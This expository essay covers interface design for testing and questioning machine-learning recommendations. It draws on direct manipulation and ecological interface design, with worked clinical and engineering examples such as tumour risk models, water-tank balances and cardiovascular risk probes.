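# Interfaces for testing and questioning machine-learning recommendations: design and evidence

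## What these interfaces are meant to do

A machine-learning recommendation is a score, a ranking or a proposed action that a program computes from a model fitted to past cases. The simplest interface shows a decision-maker only that result. Others let her see how the relevant quantities relate, change them and see the effects, so that she can test the recommendation before acting on it. Their designers draw on ideas about how people work with computers and how people see, which are much older than the models.

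Suppose a gynaecologist has a patient with a suspicious ovarian tumour. A model puts the risk of malignancy at 0.14, and her clinic refers anyone at 0.1 or above for specialised cancer surgery. The patient is invented, but *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of model and used this threshold. Before acting, the gynaecologist would need to know which group of patients the 14% describes, and whether the model's makers had patients like this one in their data. She would also ask which measurements pushed the figure over the threshold, whether the laboratory supplied them all or the software filled in a missing blood test, and whether the figure would drop below 0.1 if the sonographer had judged the solid part of the tumour slightly smaller. Finally, she would need to know what the tumour is if it is not cancer,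 and whether specialised surgery would leave this woman better off.

### From past cases to a score

The makers of a model start from records of patients whose outcomes they know. Barreñada and colleagues used records of 1,122 patients from Leuven who had undergone surgery, and described each patient by six predictors: age, the largest diameter of the tumour, the proportion of solid tissue, the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether the ultrasound showed small projections with blood flow. Their preferred model was a logistic regression. In its simplest form, it multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get *z*, and turns *z* into a probability by *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Fitting the model means searching for the weights that bring these probabilities closest, on average, to the past patients' actual outcomes. For a new patient, the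 program puts her values into the same formula.

The recommendation comes from comparing *p* with a threshold that somebody has to choose. A threshold of 0.1 makes sense if a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless referral, because among ten patients at that risk, missing the one expected cancer would do as much harm as nine needless referrals. Whoever chooses the threshold has to judge that ratio, because data on tumours cannot determine it.

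The score estimates how often the event occurs among people with the same predictor values. A different set of predictors would put the same woman in a different group with a different rate, and neither a benign nor a malignant tumour would refute the 0.14. A bigger problem is that good models can disagree widely about one person. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 versions of their model, varying the type of model, the handling of the measurements, the hospital that supplied the data (Leuven, Rome or Malmö) and the random sample. They ran every version on the same 100 patients. The versions did well as a group, with an average AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it) of 0.92 to 0.93. Yet even with 10,000 training patients, the central 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 0.39 on average, and 0.99 for one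 patient. About 11% of the versions put the typical patient on the other side of the 0.1 threshold from the majority.

Sampling error accounts for little of this. When the researchers kept one recipe and changed only the sample, the average span shrank from 0.22 with 400 training patients to 0.04 with 10,000. A confidence interval of the usual sort, printed beside the score, would therefore look reassuringly narrow and miss most of the disagreement. (The larger training sets were synthetic, and malignancy was common in the data, at 37%, which widens the spans.)

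A model can also be confidently wrong. The formula returns a probability for any input, including an out-of-distribution case, which is unlike those it was trained on. Fitting also favours whatever predicts the recorded outcome, even if it does so for a bad reason. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, describe how this happens in hospitals, where records include doctors' actions as well as patients' symptoms. A test order, for example, strongly suggests that a doctor is already worried. They cite a 2024 evaluation of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system for life-threatening infection. Its AUROC was 0.62 over all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning. Yang and colleagues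 caution that this exclusion also changes the mix of patients, so the drop does not measure how much the model relied on doctors' actions. Not every model fails in this way. For an updated version, a comparable exclusion moved the AUROC range only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

### Direct manipulation

A bare 0.14 settles none of the gynaecologist's questions, and typing queries into a computer between two appointments is a poor way to pursue them. Direct manipulation means acting on a visible object of interest by quick, small, reversible physical actions instead of typed commands. Ben Shneiderman (1983), in *Direct Manipulation*, arrived at the idea by asking what certain well-loved programs had in common. He found three features:

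- The object of interest stays visible.
- The user acts on it physically, by pointing, dragging or pressing a labelled button, with no command syntax to remember.
- Actions are rapid, incremental and reversible, and their effects appear at once.

His favourite example was driving. A driver turns the wheel, watches the scene swing round and corrects, rather than typing "LEFT 30 DEGREES" and then issuing another command to find out where the car is. VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, is closer to what the gynaecologist needs. When a user changed one cost, the program updated every figure that depended on it and immediately showed the effect on profits. For testing ideas, reversibility probably matters most, because a user who guesses wrong loses only a second or two and isn't committed to anything.

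Shneiderman was describing what made users enthusiastic. The performance figure he cites comes from text editing, where people needed half as much time with full-screen editors as with line-by-line ones. In his later *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he used the idea to argue against autonomous software agents. He argued that people who answer for a decision need tools they can predict and control, and that promoters of agents seldom discuss who is responsible when something fails. That argument fits medicine well. His evidence, though, was that pilots switch off automatic devices and that people distrust their own programming of a video recorder. This is evidence about what users want, and it shows very little about how well they judge.

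Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) argue in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* that some interfaces feel direct because they reduce the mental work of crossing two gaps. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person intends and the actions the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the display presents and what the person needs to know to tell whether she has reached her goal. For example, someone who wants to control how fast water rises in a tank, but has only a meter for the current level, must read it repeatedly and work out the rate in her head, which she wouldn't have to do if the display showed the rate.

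Each gulf has two parts. Semantic distance is the mismatch between the interface's terms and the terms the person thinks in, as with the tank. Articulatory distance is the mismatch between a meaning and its physical form. A moving graph and a table of numbers can show the same change, but the graph also looks like that change. Our gynaecologist may wonder whether the model would still recommend surgery if the solid area were half as large. If she has to reopen the record, edit a field and run the program again to find out, the gulf of execution is wide. If the result is another bare number, which she must compare from memory with the last one and with the threshold, the gulf of evaluation is wide too.

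Hutchins and colleagues concede that the older style of interface has advantages over direct manipulation. Scripts do repetitive work better, and pointing and dragging make the user responsible for precision. Direct manipulation also handles variables and whole classes of things badly. That matters here because, although changing one patient's CA125 is easy, how the model treats all women over sixty with a high CA125 is a question about a class, and a typed query may suit it better. An interface that fits one task closely loses generality, and one that fits how people already think may never offer them a new way of thinking. Directness also doesn't make up for a poor understanding of the field. Long practice can make even a clumsy interface feel direct, so users' reports of directness are weak evidence about a design. For example, the paper quotes an expert user of the text editor vi who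 need only think of deleting a word and his fingers type the command automatically.

### Direct perception

The other line of thought goes back to the psychologist James Gibson. He held that the light reaching an observer already has a structure that specifies the surroundings, and that the observer picks up this structure by looking and moving about. In *“Information” in Visual Theory* (1969), an unpublished manuscript, he wrote that such information "has only to be attended to, it does not have to be interpreted". This set him against the view that perception is an inference from meagre sensations, as Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018) recount in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*. A display designer can borrow a weaker version of the idea, in which direct perception means seeing a relation that matters for the decision in the shape of the display, without having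 to calculate it. Vicente and Rasmussen, who brought Gibson's idea into the design of control rooms, illustrate the difference between calculation and direct perception with two instruments in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (1990). To find the area of a triangle with a ruler, one measures lengths, remembers the formula and multiplies. A polar planimeter measures the area of any flat figure directly, so its user needs neither lengths nor a formula.

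The planimeter can only measure areas, so it also has the loss of generality that Hutchins and colleagues describe. Gibson's ideas are also difficult to apply to screens, because he was writing about light from real surfaces, whereas a designer decides what shape represents each relation on a screen. If the designer has the relation wrong, the viewer will see the wrong relation just as effortlessly. Vicente and Rasmussen address this with ecological interface design, a method that begins by analysing the constraints of the field of work and then makes them visible in the display.

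The word "direct" has had several meanings, and Flach (1988) compared its uses in *Direct Manipulation, Direct Engagement, and Direct Perception*. A display or control can be direct in one sense but not in another. A printed chart can let a doctor see a relation at a glance but gives her nothing to change. If she moves a slider that returns only a number, she can change something but sees very little.

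### Three kinds of hypothesis

The gynaecologist has three kinds of question, and evidence that answers one kind can leave the others unanswered.

A hypothesis about the case is a claim about what is wrong with this patient, for example, that the tumour is malignant or that it is a benign cyst that has bled. Evidence for or against it comes from the patient, through another scan or a pathologist's examination of the tissue.

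A hypothesis about the model concerns why it gave this output or where it fails. She might suspect that the score exceeds 0.1 only because the software filled in a missing CA125 value. She could test this with a what-if probe, which changes one or more inputs to see how the output changes. She might also suspect that the model does badly on patients from other hospitals, and to test that she would need its record on those patients.

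A user may want to test a hypothesis about what will happen if she treats a patient, but a predictive model is easy to misread for this purpose. As Yang and colleagues point out, treatment changes the outcome that the model predicts. A model of mortality therefore describes what happens under the care that patients actually received, and finding the effect of giving or withholding a drug requires a causal or comparative study. For example, a model of deaths from infection might include "early antibiotics" among its inputs. Doctors give antibiotics early to the patients they are worried about, so early treatment may be associated with death in the records, and the predicted risk may fall when a user switches the input to "no". That result is true of the model, but withholding antibiotics because of it could kill the patient. Good interface design may encourage this mistake. Hutchins and colleagues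 compare the user of a well-made display to a theatre audience, which willingly forgets that the players are actors.

In practice, the three kinds of question arise together. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), all but one physician said that, given an interface with an AI recommendation, they would start with the patient summary, check their thinking against a medical algorithm and look at the recommendation last. If they do, they already have a hypothesis about the case when they see whether the recommendation matches it. One clinician in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) said that a match gives "an extra level of confidence". Clinicians saw the most potential for AI to help with atypical patients, but with those patients they doubted whether it had accounted for every relevant factor, and this doubt is a hypothesis about the model.

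A score that matches a physician's judgment can also be weaker confirmation than it seems. If the model has learned from doctors' orders, a physician who suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test may raise the score by ordering it. The score then partly reflects her own suspicion.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Both definitions assume there is a correct answer to compare the advice with, which can be hard to establish. If the gynaecologist refers her patient and the tumour proves benign, the referral may still have been the right decision given a risk of 0.14. Researchers who want to count the two errors need either cases with a settled answer or a standard for good decisions that does not depend on one patient's outcome.

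An interface for questioning recommendations should help a person tell good advice from bad. If it only makes her more doubtful of all advice, she will accept fewer wrong recommendations but reject more right ones, and may make more errors overall. For example, if a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, someone who always follows it gets 80 right, and all 20 of her errors are over-reliance. If a display leads her to reject 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations but also 15 of the 80 right ones, her over-reliance halves, but she gets only 75 cases right.

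## The ecological theory of displays, and whether it carries over to learned models

Ecological interface design grew out of studies of accidents in power stations and aircraft. In the 1960s, researchers at Risø, Denmark's national laboratory, set out to make nuclear plant equipment more reliable, and soon concluded that their analysis had to include the operators. According to *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992), the group reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents and found that people made the damaging errors in situations that were new to them and that the designers had not foreseen. In ordinary conditions, a trained operator can often make up for a poor display.

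This finding undermines a common way of designing control rooms, in which engineers list the likely faults, work out what an operator needs to diagnose each one, and display that. If a fault is not on the list, the operator may lack the information to recognise it. Vicente and Rasmussen proposed displaying the relations that hold whenever the plant works properly, because any fault, foreseen or not, breaks at least one of them. Learned models have a similar weakness with out-of-distribution cases, so the same remedy might work for them.

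### Analysing a tank of water

DURESS is a simulated water-heating plant that Vicente used to try out the method. It has two tanks, but one is enough to show the idea. Water enters through an inflow valve, a heater warms it, and it leaves through an outflow valve. The operator has to supply water at the rate and temperature that customers want.

The designer starts with the work domain, which is the system the person is trying to control, apart from any interface. The designer describes it at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Vicente and Rasmussen call this description an abstraction hierarchy, and found five levels useful for process plants.

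| Level | What it describes | One tank of DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Enough water at the right temperature |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | The balances of mass and energy |
| Generalised function | The basic jobs the plant does | Supplying, storing and heating water |
| Physical function | Components, their characteristics and their connections | The valves and heater, with their capacities |
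| Physical form | Appearance and location | Where each valve is and what it looks like |

Every level describes the same tank. The level above an item gives the reason for it, and the level below gives the means of achieving it. For example, the heater is there to heat water, heating adds energy to the tank, and the energy is needed because customers want the water at a certain temperature.

Most of the help with unforeseen faults comes from the balances. Let *M* be the mass of water in the tank, and *F*in and *F*out the flows in and out. Then the mass changes at the rate

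d*M*/d*t* = *F*in − *F*out.

Let *E* be the heat energy in the water, counted from 0 °C, *P* the heater's power, *T* the temperature of the tank, *T*in that of the incoming water, and *c* the energy that warms a kilogram of water by one degree (4.19 kilojoules). Then

d*E*/d*t* = *P* + *cF*in*T*in − *cF*out*T*, and *T* = *E*/(*cM*).

Suppose the tank holds 1,000 kg of water at 40 °C, and each second 2 kg enter at 10 °C and 2 kg leave. Keeping the water at 40 °C takes 2 × 4.19 × 30, or about 251 kilowatts of heat. If the meters still read 2 kg in and 2 kg out, but the measured mass in the tank falls by half a kilogram a second, the readings violate the mass balance. Either water is escaping or an instrument is wrong. The operator can see this even if the designers never thought of a leak, and she can go down the hierarchy to look for the pipe or meter responsible.

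A traditional control room has one dial for each sensor, so it would show all of these figures and leave the subtraction to her. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) compare using such a room to tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms while watching 15 meters that give the coordinates of the laces, the arms and the shoe. Even a broken lace would be hard to notice.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

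The hierarchy determines what the display should contain. Vicente and Rasmussen decided how to present that content using three types of human behaviour that Rasmussen had described in 1983. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic, like keeping a car in its lane. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar cue prompts a familiar action, as when an operator sees that a tank is low and opens the inflow valve. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how the system works. It is slow and takes effort, and people need it when neither habits nor rules fit.

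Vicente and Rasmussen derive a design principle each for skills, rules and knowledge. To support skills, the interface should let people act directly on the display. For rules, each constraint should have its own consistent visible cue. For knowledge, the display should show the hierarchy, so that the operator doesn't have to keep the workings of the plant in her head. The interface should never force her to reason about something she could see, but it should support her when she has to reason.

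The principle about cues is meant to keep operators from relying on signs that usually, but not always, accompany the state that matters. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a light showed whether the control system had signalled a relief valve to close. Operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but the valve was stuck open. A risk score is also a sign of this kind. A rule such as "refer anyone at 0.1 or above" works as long as the correlations behind the score hold. They may not hold for an unusual patient, and the score alone gives her doctor nothing else to reason from.

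### Seeing the parts and the whole

A configural display is a graphic in which individual values stay readable while their arrangement shows a higher-order relation. For the tank, it could be a rectangle with the mass as its width and the temperature as its height, so that its area is proportional to the energy. If 200 kg of water at 10 °C flows into the 1,000 kg at 40 °C while the heater and outflow are off, the rectangle becomes wider, its height drops to 35 °C, and its area grows only slightly. The operator can read each value or see the whole change at once. The DURESS display is more elaborate. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes its animated funnel, which shows the stored energy and its trend and is linked by lines to the heater and the flows.

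In *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?*, Flach (2018) insists that displays should show both details and relations, which designers used to think they had to choose between. He also claims, more contentiously, that a display should shape people's mental models rather than match the ones they already have. One of his examples is a landing display that shows an aircraft's energy. The idea came from aeronautical engineers, who had found that autopilots were more stable when they used energy as feedback, but most pilots were very sceptical that it would help.

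The display suggests thinking about the controls in terms of energy. The throttle changes the aircraft's total energy and the stick moves energy between speed and height, though a pilot might naturally associate the throttle with speed and the stick with height. At height *h* and speed *v*, the total can be written as a height, *h* + *v*²/2*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For an aircraft that should be flying at 70 metres a second, an extra 2 metres a second is worth about 14 metres of height. A pilot who is 14 metres too low and 2 metres a second too fast therefore has the right total energy and can correct both errors with the stick. Separate dials for speed and height show both errors but not that one correction will fix them.

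This example supports Flach's point that interviewing users is not enough. But stable autopilots do not prove that pilots will fly better with the display, and a display that shapes how people think is better for it only if the relation it shows is true. An energy display meets that condition because it is based on mechanics, whereas users of a display built around a learned model would learn whatever associations the model had picked up, true or not.

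### Acting in order to find out

The first premise of *Ecological Interface Design: Some Premises* (Flach, 2000) is that a person and a machine form a closed loop. An operator acts on what she sees, and her actions change what she sees next. People sometimes act to reach a goal and sometimes to learn how the system responds, which psychologists call exploratory action. For example, a driver on an empty winter road may touch the brake to find out whether the road is icy, which she may not be able to tell by looking, rather than to slow down.

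Exploring a power station in this way is a bad idea. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that such plants respond slowly, so the operator cannot correct continuously as a driver does, and that a wrong action can be catastrophic. The operator has to think through the consequences before acting. Flach proposes making the display an analog simulation, on which people can test a hypothesis before committing to it. On the display for our tank, an operator might drag the heater setting from 251 to 300 kilowatts, see that the water would start to warm by about 0.7 °C a minute, and drag it back, all without changing the real heater.

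Simulation also helps when a system has too many variables to draw at once. Van Paassen's group, which designs displays for pilots and air traffic controllers, uses animated what-if manipulation in such cases. In the group's experiments with a display for keeping aircraft apart, pilots seldom acted on it immediately and first used it to understand the geometry of the conflict. People will make mistakes as they explore, and Rasmussen and Vicente argue in *Coping with human errors through system design* that many errors result from the way people learn and adapt. They want interfaces that help people recover from errors, since training and good design cannot remove them all.

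### The argument applied to a learned model

The case for ecological displays can be put as three premises:

- The field of work has constraints, and a designer can draw them.
- People are good at picking up visible patterns.
- Acting on a display reveals relations that looking at it does not.

If all three hold, a person with such a display should cope better with unfamiliar situations and judge better whether advice makes sense. All three are plausible for the water tank, but they may not hold for a model fitted to past cases.

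The first difficulty in applying the theory to learned models is with the constraints. A designer can draw some of a learned model's regularities exactly. In the logistic regression that scores ovarian tumours, the weighted predictors and the constant always add up to *z*, so a row of bars could show each contribution and the total. In the water system, a mismatch between the meters and the tank reveals a fault because the water itself must obey conservation of mass. The tumour model's sum follows only from its formula, so the bars still add up when the model is wrong about a patient.

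The formula also accepts combinations of inputs that no patient could have. Sonographers count small projections from the wall of a cyst as solid tissue, so a tumour with projections must have some solid tissue. If each input had a separate control, a user could enter projections but no solid tissue, and the program would still return a probability. Unlike the physical laws governing water, which are the same in every plant, the associations between predictors and disease can change from one hospital to another.

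Flach evidently does not restrict constraints to laws of nature, since his ecological displays include one that uses published models of cardiovascular risk as its background. But those models are equations fitted to past patients, and no physical law ensures that they stay accurate when the patients change.

The claim about perception concerns people, so it may well hold whatever the display shows, including a false pattern. There is also a limit to how much a picture can show. Van Paassen and colleagues report that one of their alternative displays for separating aircraft drew constraints in shapes too complex to use, though the problem involved only the motion of a few aircraft. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs has no obvious shape, and a designer who simplifies it for the screen may remove the interaction that makes the model fail.

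Exploratory action carries over best, at least for testing hypotheses about the model. Probing a formula is quick and harmless, and the same input always gives the same output. But an operator who opens a valve sees how the water responds, while a doctor who moves a slider sees only the formula's output, which involves no response from the patient. The doctor could become an expert on how the model behaves without seeing any evidence that it is wrong about patients.

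Exploring can also mislead her about treatment, as with the model that included early antibiotics. Suppose that, of 200 patients with an infection, 100 are severely ill and 100 mildly ill, and doctors give early antibiotics to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. Among the severely ill, 30% die with early treatment and 50% without it. Among the mildly ill, 5% die with it and 10% without it. In total, 25 of the 100 treated patients die, and 18 of the 100 untreated patients. If a model has early treatment as its only input, switching that input off lowers the predicted risk from 25% to 18%. Yet 60 of the 200 patients would die if nobody were treated early, and 35 if everybody were.

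### Putting the output among the constraints

A defender of the ecological approach can reply that this display shows the wrong thing, because the work domain is the patient or the plant and the model is only another instrument. On this view, the display should show the domain's constraints and place the model's output among them.

Van Paassen and colleagues' display for separating aircraft shows how this could work, although it was not designed for learned models. Usually, an algorithm predicts how close two aircraft will come and works out a manoeuvre, which the pilot receives as a warning or a command. This display instead shows the pilot which velocities would cause a conflict. Two aircraft are in conflict if their relative velocity, the pilot's own velocity minus the other aircraft's, points into the protected zone around the other aircraft. The conflicting relative velocities form a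 wedge, which the display shifts by the other aircraft's velocity so that the pilot can compare it directly with her own speed and heading. Two further boundaries show the slowest and fastest she can fly. If a program recommended a new heading, the display could draw it as an arrow. The pilot would see at once whether the arrow lay inside the wedge and which other headings were safe.

The same would work for the tank. If a learned controller recommended 300 kilowatts when 251 would hold the temperature, the energy balance would show the operator that the water would warm, even if the operator didn't know how the controller reached its figure.

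This reply deals with much of the objection about correlations, because the person checks the advice against something the model did not supply. It also applies outside physics, because Vicente and Rasmussen count purposes, laws, organisational policies and equipment limits as constraints, as well as the laws of nature. For example, a loan officer can see that someone with £300 left each month cannot keep up monthly payments of £400, whatever a credit model predicts.

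Constraints rule out bad answers but often leave many others possible. If the applicant has £600 left each month, she can afford the loan, but she may still default, and the evidence on that comes mostly from past borrowers. Similarly, a good display could show the gynaecologist that the software filled in the CA125 value or that two measurements contradict each other. It could hardly show her that the risk is 0.08 instead of 0.14, since both fit the constraints from anatomy and the scan. Where constraints do settle the answer, an ordinary calculation may be enough. People tend to use learned models where constraints leave the answer open, and there a display can help people catch gross errors but not most ordinary ones. It may still be worth having, particularly in aviation and process control, where gross errors can be fatal.

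Designers can choose whether to display a model's recommendation. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, would leave it out and show evidence for and against the options a person is considering.

### When the analysis is wrong

A display can show only the constraints its designers found, as they understood them. In the first versions of the aircraft display, for example, van Paassen and colleagues calculated the conflict zone as if an aircraft could turn instantly. A pilot who chose a heading just outside the zone could still be in conflict after completing the turn. The display was clear and easy to use, but it was wrong near the boundary, where a pilot most needs it to be right. Later versions allow for the time a turn takes, but assume that the pilot or autopilot flies it in the usual way.

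Following the method also doesn't guarantee a particular quality of analysis. McIlroy and Stanton (2015), who reviewed applications since 1992, found that designers used the framework in different ways. Two designers could also describe the same aircraft correctly, one by its speed and height and the other by its kinetic and potential energy, and these descriptions would lead to different displays.

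Some of the method's main proponents accept much of this. In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) acknowledge that their own and others' work had raised usability concerns and misconceptions about the approach. They want designers to focus on whether a representation supports productive thinking rather than on the label "ecological", which they expect to become redundant. By that standard, a completed hierarchy is not enough to justify a display.

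Writing later with van Paassen and Mulder, the same three researchers describe how they put this answer into practice. They built prototypes, watched people use them and went back to the analysis. They had little choice with the aircraft display, because pilots did not yet separate themselves from other traffic in this way, and nobody knew what strategies pilots would develop.

This is a good answer for aircraft, where a simulator can expose a false assumption within minutes. It is weaker for medicine, where a mistaken assumption about tumours may take years to discover and a doctor usually cannot learn what would have happened under the other treatment. Revision also requires experts who can recognise the missing constraint, but in many fields people turned to machine learning because nobody could write the constraints down.

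### Recent proposals for AI

Software may be one of the better places to try the approach, because programs have strict constraints that a computer can check. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, recommend ecological interface design for systems that generate text and code. They drew on early studies of assistants such as GitHub Copilot, whose users had moved from writing code to checking it and often found the checking hard. They suggest that an assistant should show how a proposed change affects the rest of the program and let programmers move between a high-level outline and the detailed code. These ideas fit the theory well, because the outline and the code resemble levels of an abstraction hierarchy and the rest of the program constrains the proposed change.

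Simkute and colleagues' general account fits the ecological theory less well, because they say that an AI system should perform consistently with its operators' mental models, preferences and expectations. The energy display might never have been built if Flach's pilots had been able to insist on that consistency. A programmer with a mistaken idea of how two files interact needs to see the dependency, even if it surprises her. Simkute and colleagues cite benefits of ecological displays in aviation, medicine and driving, but did not test one with generative AI.

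*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers more detailed recommendations, in the form of fourteen design heuristics derived from a review of 120 articles. Several restate ecological principles. Data should form patterns in which unexpected events look different from expected ones, and the display should match the complexity of the world. Other heuristics concern the automation. Users should be able to change its inputs and even construct cases in which it fails. They should also be able to see where its representation of the world is wrong, including when the automation has no means of detecting this. For example, mud on a self-driving car's sensors may cause the car to register a clear road as full of obstacles.

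Jalaeian and colleagues want displays to make such failures visible by showing the automation's assessment of the situation beside other information about the world, and by showing which data only the person has and which only the machine has. This is close to the reply that the output belongs among the domain's constraints, but it adds something useful for fields with few firm laws. A doctor who knows that the model never received last week's scan has a reason to doubt its score, even if no constraint is broken.

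The researchers revised the heuristics after eight practitioners had used them on five designs, and again after thirteen others had each applied them to two technologies. These trials give evidence about whether designers can understand and use the heuristics, but not about whether the resulting displays improve anybody's decisions. Jalaeian and colleagues say that the heuristics still need empirical evaluation.

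Hattab (2026), in *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and would replace the correlational model. He argues that AI stops people from seeing how their actions cause effects, and that popular explanation methods do not restore this understanding. These methods can show that fever contributed strongly to a diagnosis, but not whether the fever caused the condition or whether something else caused both. His proposed system combines a causal model, a layer that translates the model's results and uncertainties into explanations, and an interface that he compares to a cockpit. Users can override decisions, add information and rerun the analysis under their own hypotheses.

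The causal model is meant to estimate what happens when someone intervenes. In the antibiotics example, the probability of death among patients in the records who did not receive early treatment, P(death | no early treatment), is 18%. The probability if doctors withheld early treatment from everyone, P(death | do(no early treatment)), is 30%. If the slider used the second figure, users would learn something true about treatment by exploring, and much of the ecological argument would apply again.

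The second figure is hard to get in practice. In the example, the severity of each patient's illness was known, but real records may omit it, and a hidden common cause can then distort a causal model too. Hattab acknowledges that current methods are inadequate for many clinical settings, that the necessary data are usually missing from training sets, and that a polished interface could show users "causal mirages". His paper is a workshop proposal and reports no test with users. If the causal model is wrong, his cockpit could mislead a doctor more than a bare score does, because moving a control marked "surgery" and watching the risk fall gives her much more reason than a score of 0.14 to think she is seeing the effect of surgery.

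## How a display lets a person question a model

A doctor can estimate a patient's risk of heart disease, as a percentage, by entering the patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol into a calculator. Several such calculators are based on the Framingham study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. In a 2012 doctoral thesis, Flach's student Tim McEwen took the Framingham formula apart and rebuilt it as a display that physicians can manipulate, as Flach recounts in *Clinical Consultant*.

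McEwen, Flach and Elder (2014), in *Interfaces to Medical Information Systems*, describe a touch-tablet version of an interface that presents cardiovascular health at three levels: the patient's test values, his general state of health according to a published risk model, and treatment guides drawn from published standards of best practice. In *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?*, Flach adds that the physician sees the total risk and how much each value contributes to it, and can change the values to see how the risk changes.

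An invented formula, which nobody should use on a real patient, shows what happens when she does:

log-odds = −5 + 0.05 × age + 0.02 × (systolic pressure − 120) + 0.7 if the patient smokes.

The program converts log-odds to a probability as the tumour model does. For a 60-year-old smoker with a systolic pressure of 150, age adds 3.0 to the log-odds, pressure 0.6 and smoking 0.7. These bring the total log-odds to −0.7, a risk of about 33%. The physician can then change the blood pressure entered for the patient, the smoking status or both.

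| Systolic pressure | Smoker | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Yes | −0.7 | 33% |
| 150 | No | −1.4 | 20% |
| 130 | Yes | −1.1 | 25% |
| 130 | No | −1.8 | 14% |

Software for data scientists offers similar controls for almost any model. Prospector (2016) let analysts change one patient's values and see how the prediction changed. Gamut (2019) did this for models that add up a separate curve for each input. Google's What-If Tool (2018) let users edit a case, find its nearest counterfactual and change the decision threshold, all in one window. Later toolkits include Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, which began with language models in 2020, and Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard (2021). The operations have changed less than the software, and each operation can mislead users in a different way.

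### Changing one input

A what-if probe changes one of the patient's values and compares the model's output before and after the change. The difference shows the physician how much the output depends on that value for this patient.

The gynaecologist can try every plausible figure in place of the CA125 value that the software filled in. If the score never drops below 0.1, the missing blood test could not have changed the recommendation, but if it crosses that threshold in the middle of the range, she has good reason to order the test.

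The results of several probes are hard to combine because the effect of each change on the risk depends on the changes made before it. In the table, removing smoking first lowers the risk by 13 percentage points, and then lowering blood pressure reduces it by another 6. In the opposite order, blood pressure accounts for 8 points and smoking for 11. Smoking therefore has no single contribution in percentage points. Its contribution in log-odds is always 0.7, but few physicians think in log-odds.

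The lengths of bars that show each value's contribution also depend on an arbitrary choice of baseline patient. The formula counts age from zero, so age adds 3.0 and has the longest bar. A designer could write the same formula as −2.5 + 0.05 × (age − 50) and so on, without changing any patient's risk. Age would then add only 0.5 for our smoker and have the shortest bar of the three. Both charts are correct, but a physician who doesn't know the baseline could draw opposite conclusions from them.

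Reading a probe as the effect of an action is more dangerous. The formula compares 60-year-old smokers with 60-year-old non-smokers who have the same blood pressure. Many of those non-smokers may never have smoked, whereas a man who quits tomorrow may have smoked for forty years. The drop from 33% to 20% is a difference between two groups, and his own benefit from quitting could be larger or smaller. Similarly, a blood pressure of 130 that he reaches with tablets may not carry the same risk as 130 in someone who never needed them.

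People who build and sell these displays encourage the causal reading. *Ecological Interface for Assessing Cardiac Disease* (McEwen, Flach and Elder, 2012) describes interactive "experiments" that illustrate the potential benefits of various treatments. BlueHalo's *Cardiac Consultant* (2022), a brochure for a later product based on the display, promises that patients will see how smoking and weight affect their scores and so feel able to change their habits. This probably does little harm, because plenty of other evidence shows that smoking damages the heart. But that evidence doesn't come from the display, which would look just as persuasive if an association in its model were the reverse of the true effect.

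In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a well-known case in which models fitted to pneumonia patients' records predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have sent home people who badly needed treatment. Caruana's group recommended models that show each input's effect on the prediction as a separate curve, so that a doctor can notice a misleading effect like this one and remove it.

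A doctor still needs medical knowledge to notice the error. Asthma is an easy case, because any doctor who ticks that box and sees the predicted risk fall will know that something is wrong. The error is harder to notice when the input is a treatment, such as early antibiotics. If the risk falls when the doctor switches the treatment on or off, the change looks like the advice she was hoping for.

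The tablet display partly remedies this because its treatment guides come from standards of practice, not the risk formula. A physician can use the guides to decide on treatment and use the probes only to question the formula. Microsoft's dashboard also has separate components for testing what-if changes to a model's inputs and for trying to estimate causal effects, but the separation helps only if users know the reason for it.

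### Sweeping an input across its range

A single probe tests one value, but the program can also move one input through a whole range, hold the patient's other values fixed, and plot the outputs as a curve. For our smoker, the risk rises from 18% at a pressure of 110 to 47% at 180. For a 40-year-old non-smoker, it rises from 4% to 14% over the same range. The weight on pressure is the same for both men, but the curves differ because a given change in log-odds moves the probability more when the risk is closer to 50%.

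Partial dependence averages such curves over many patients. If patient *i* has the values *x*ᵢ, and *v* is the value being tested for one input, the average is

PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*v*, the other values of *x*ᵢ).

The program sets every patient's blood pressure to 110, averages their predicted risks, then does the same for 111, 112 and so on. This suits questions about a group of patients, such as women over sixty, because the program can average over only those patients.

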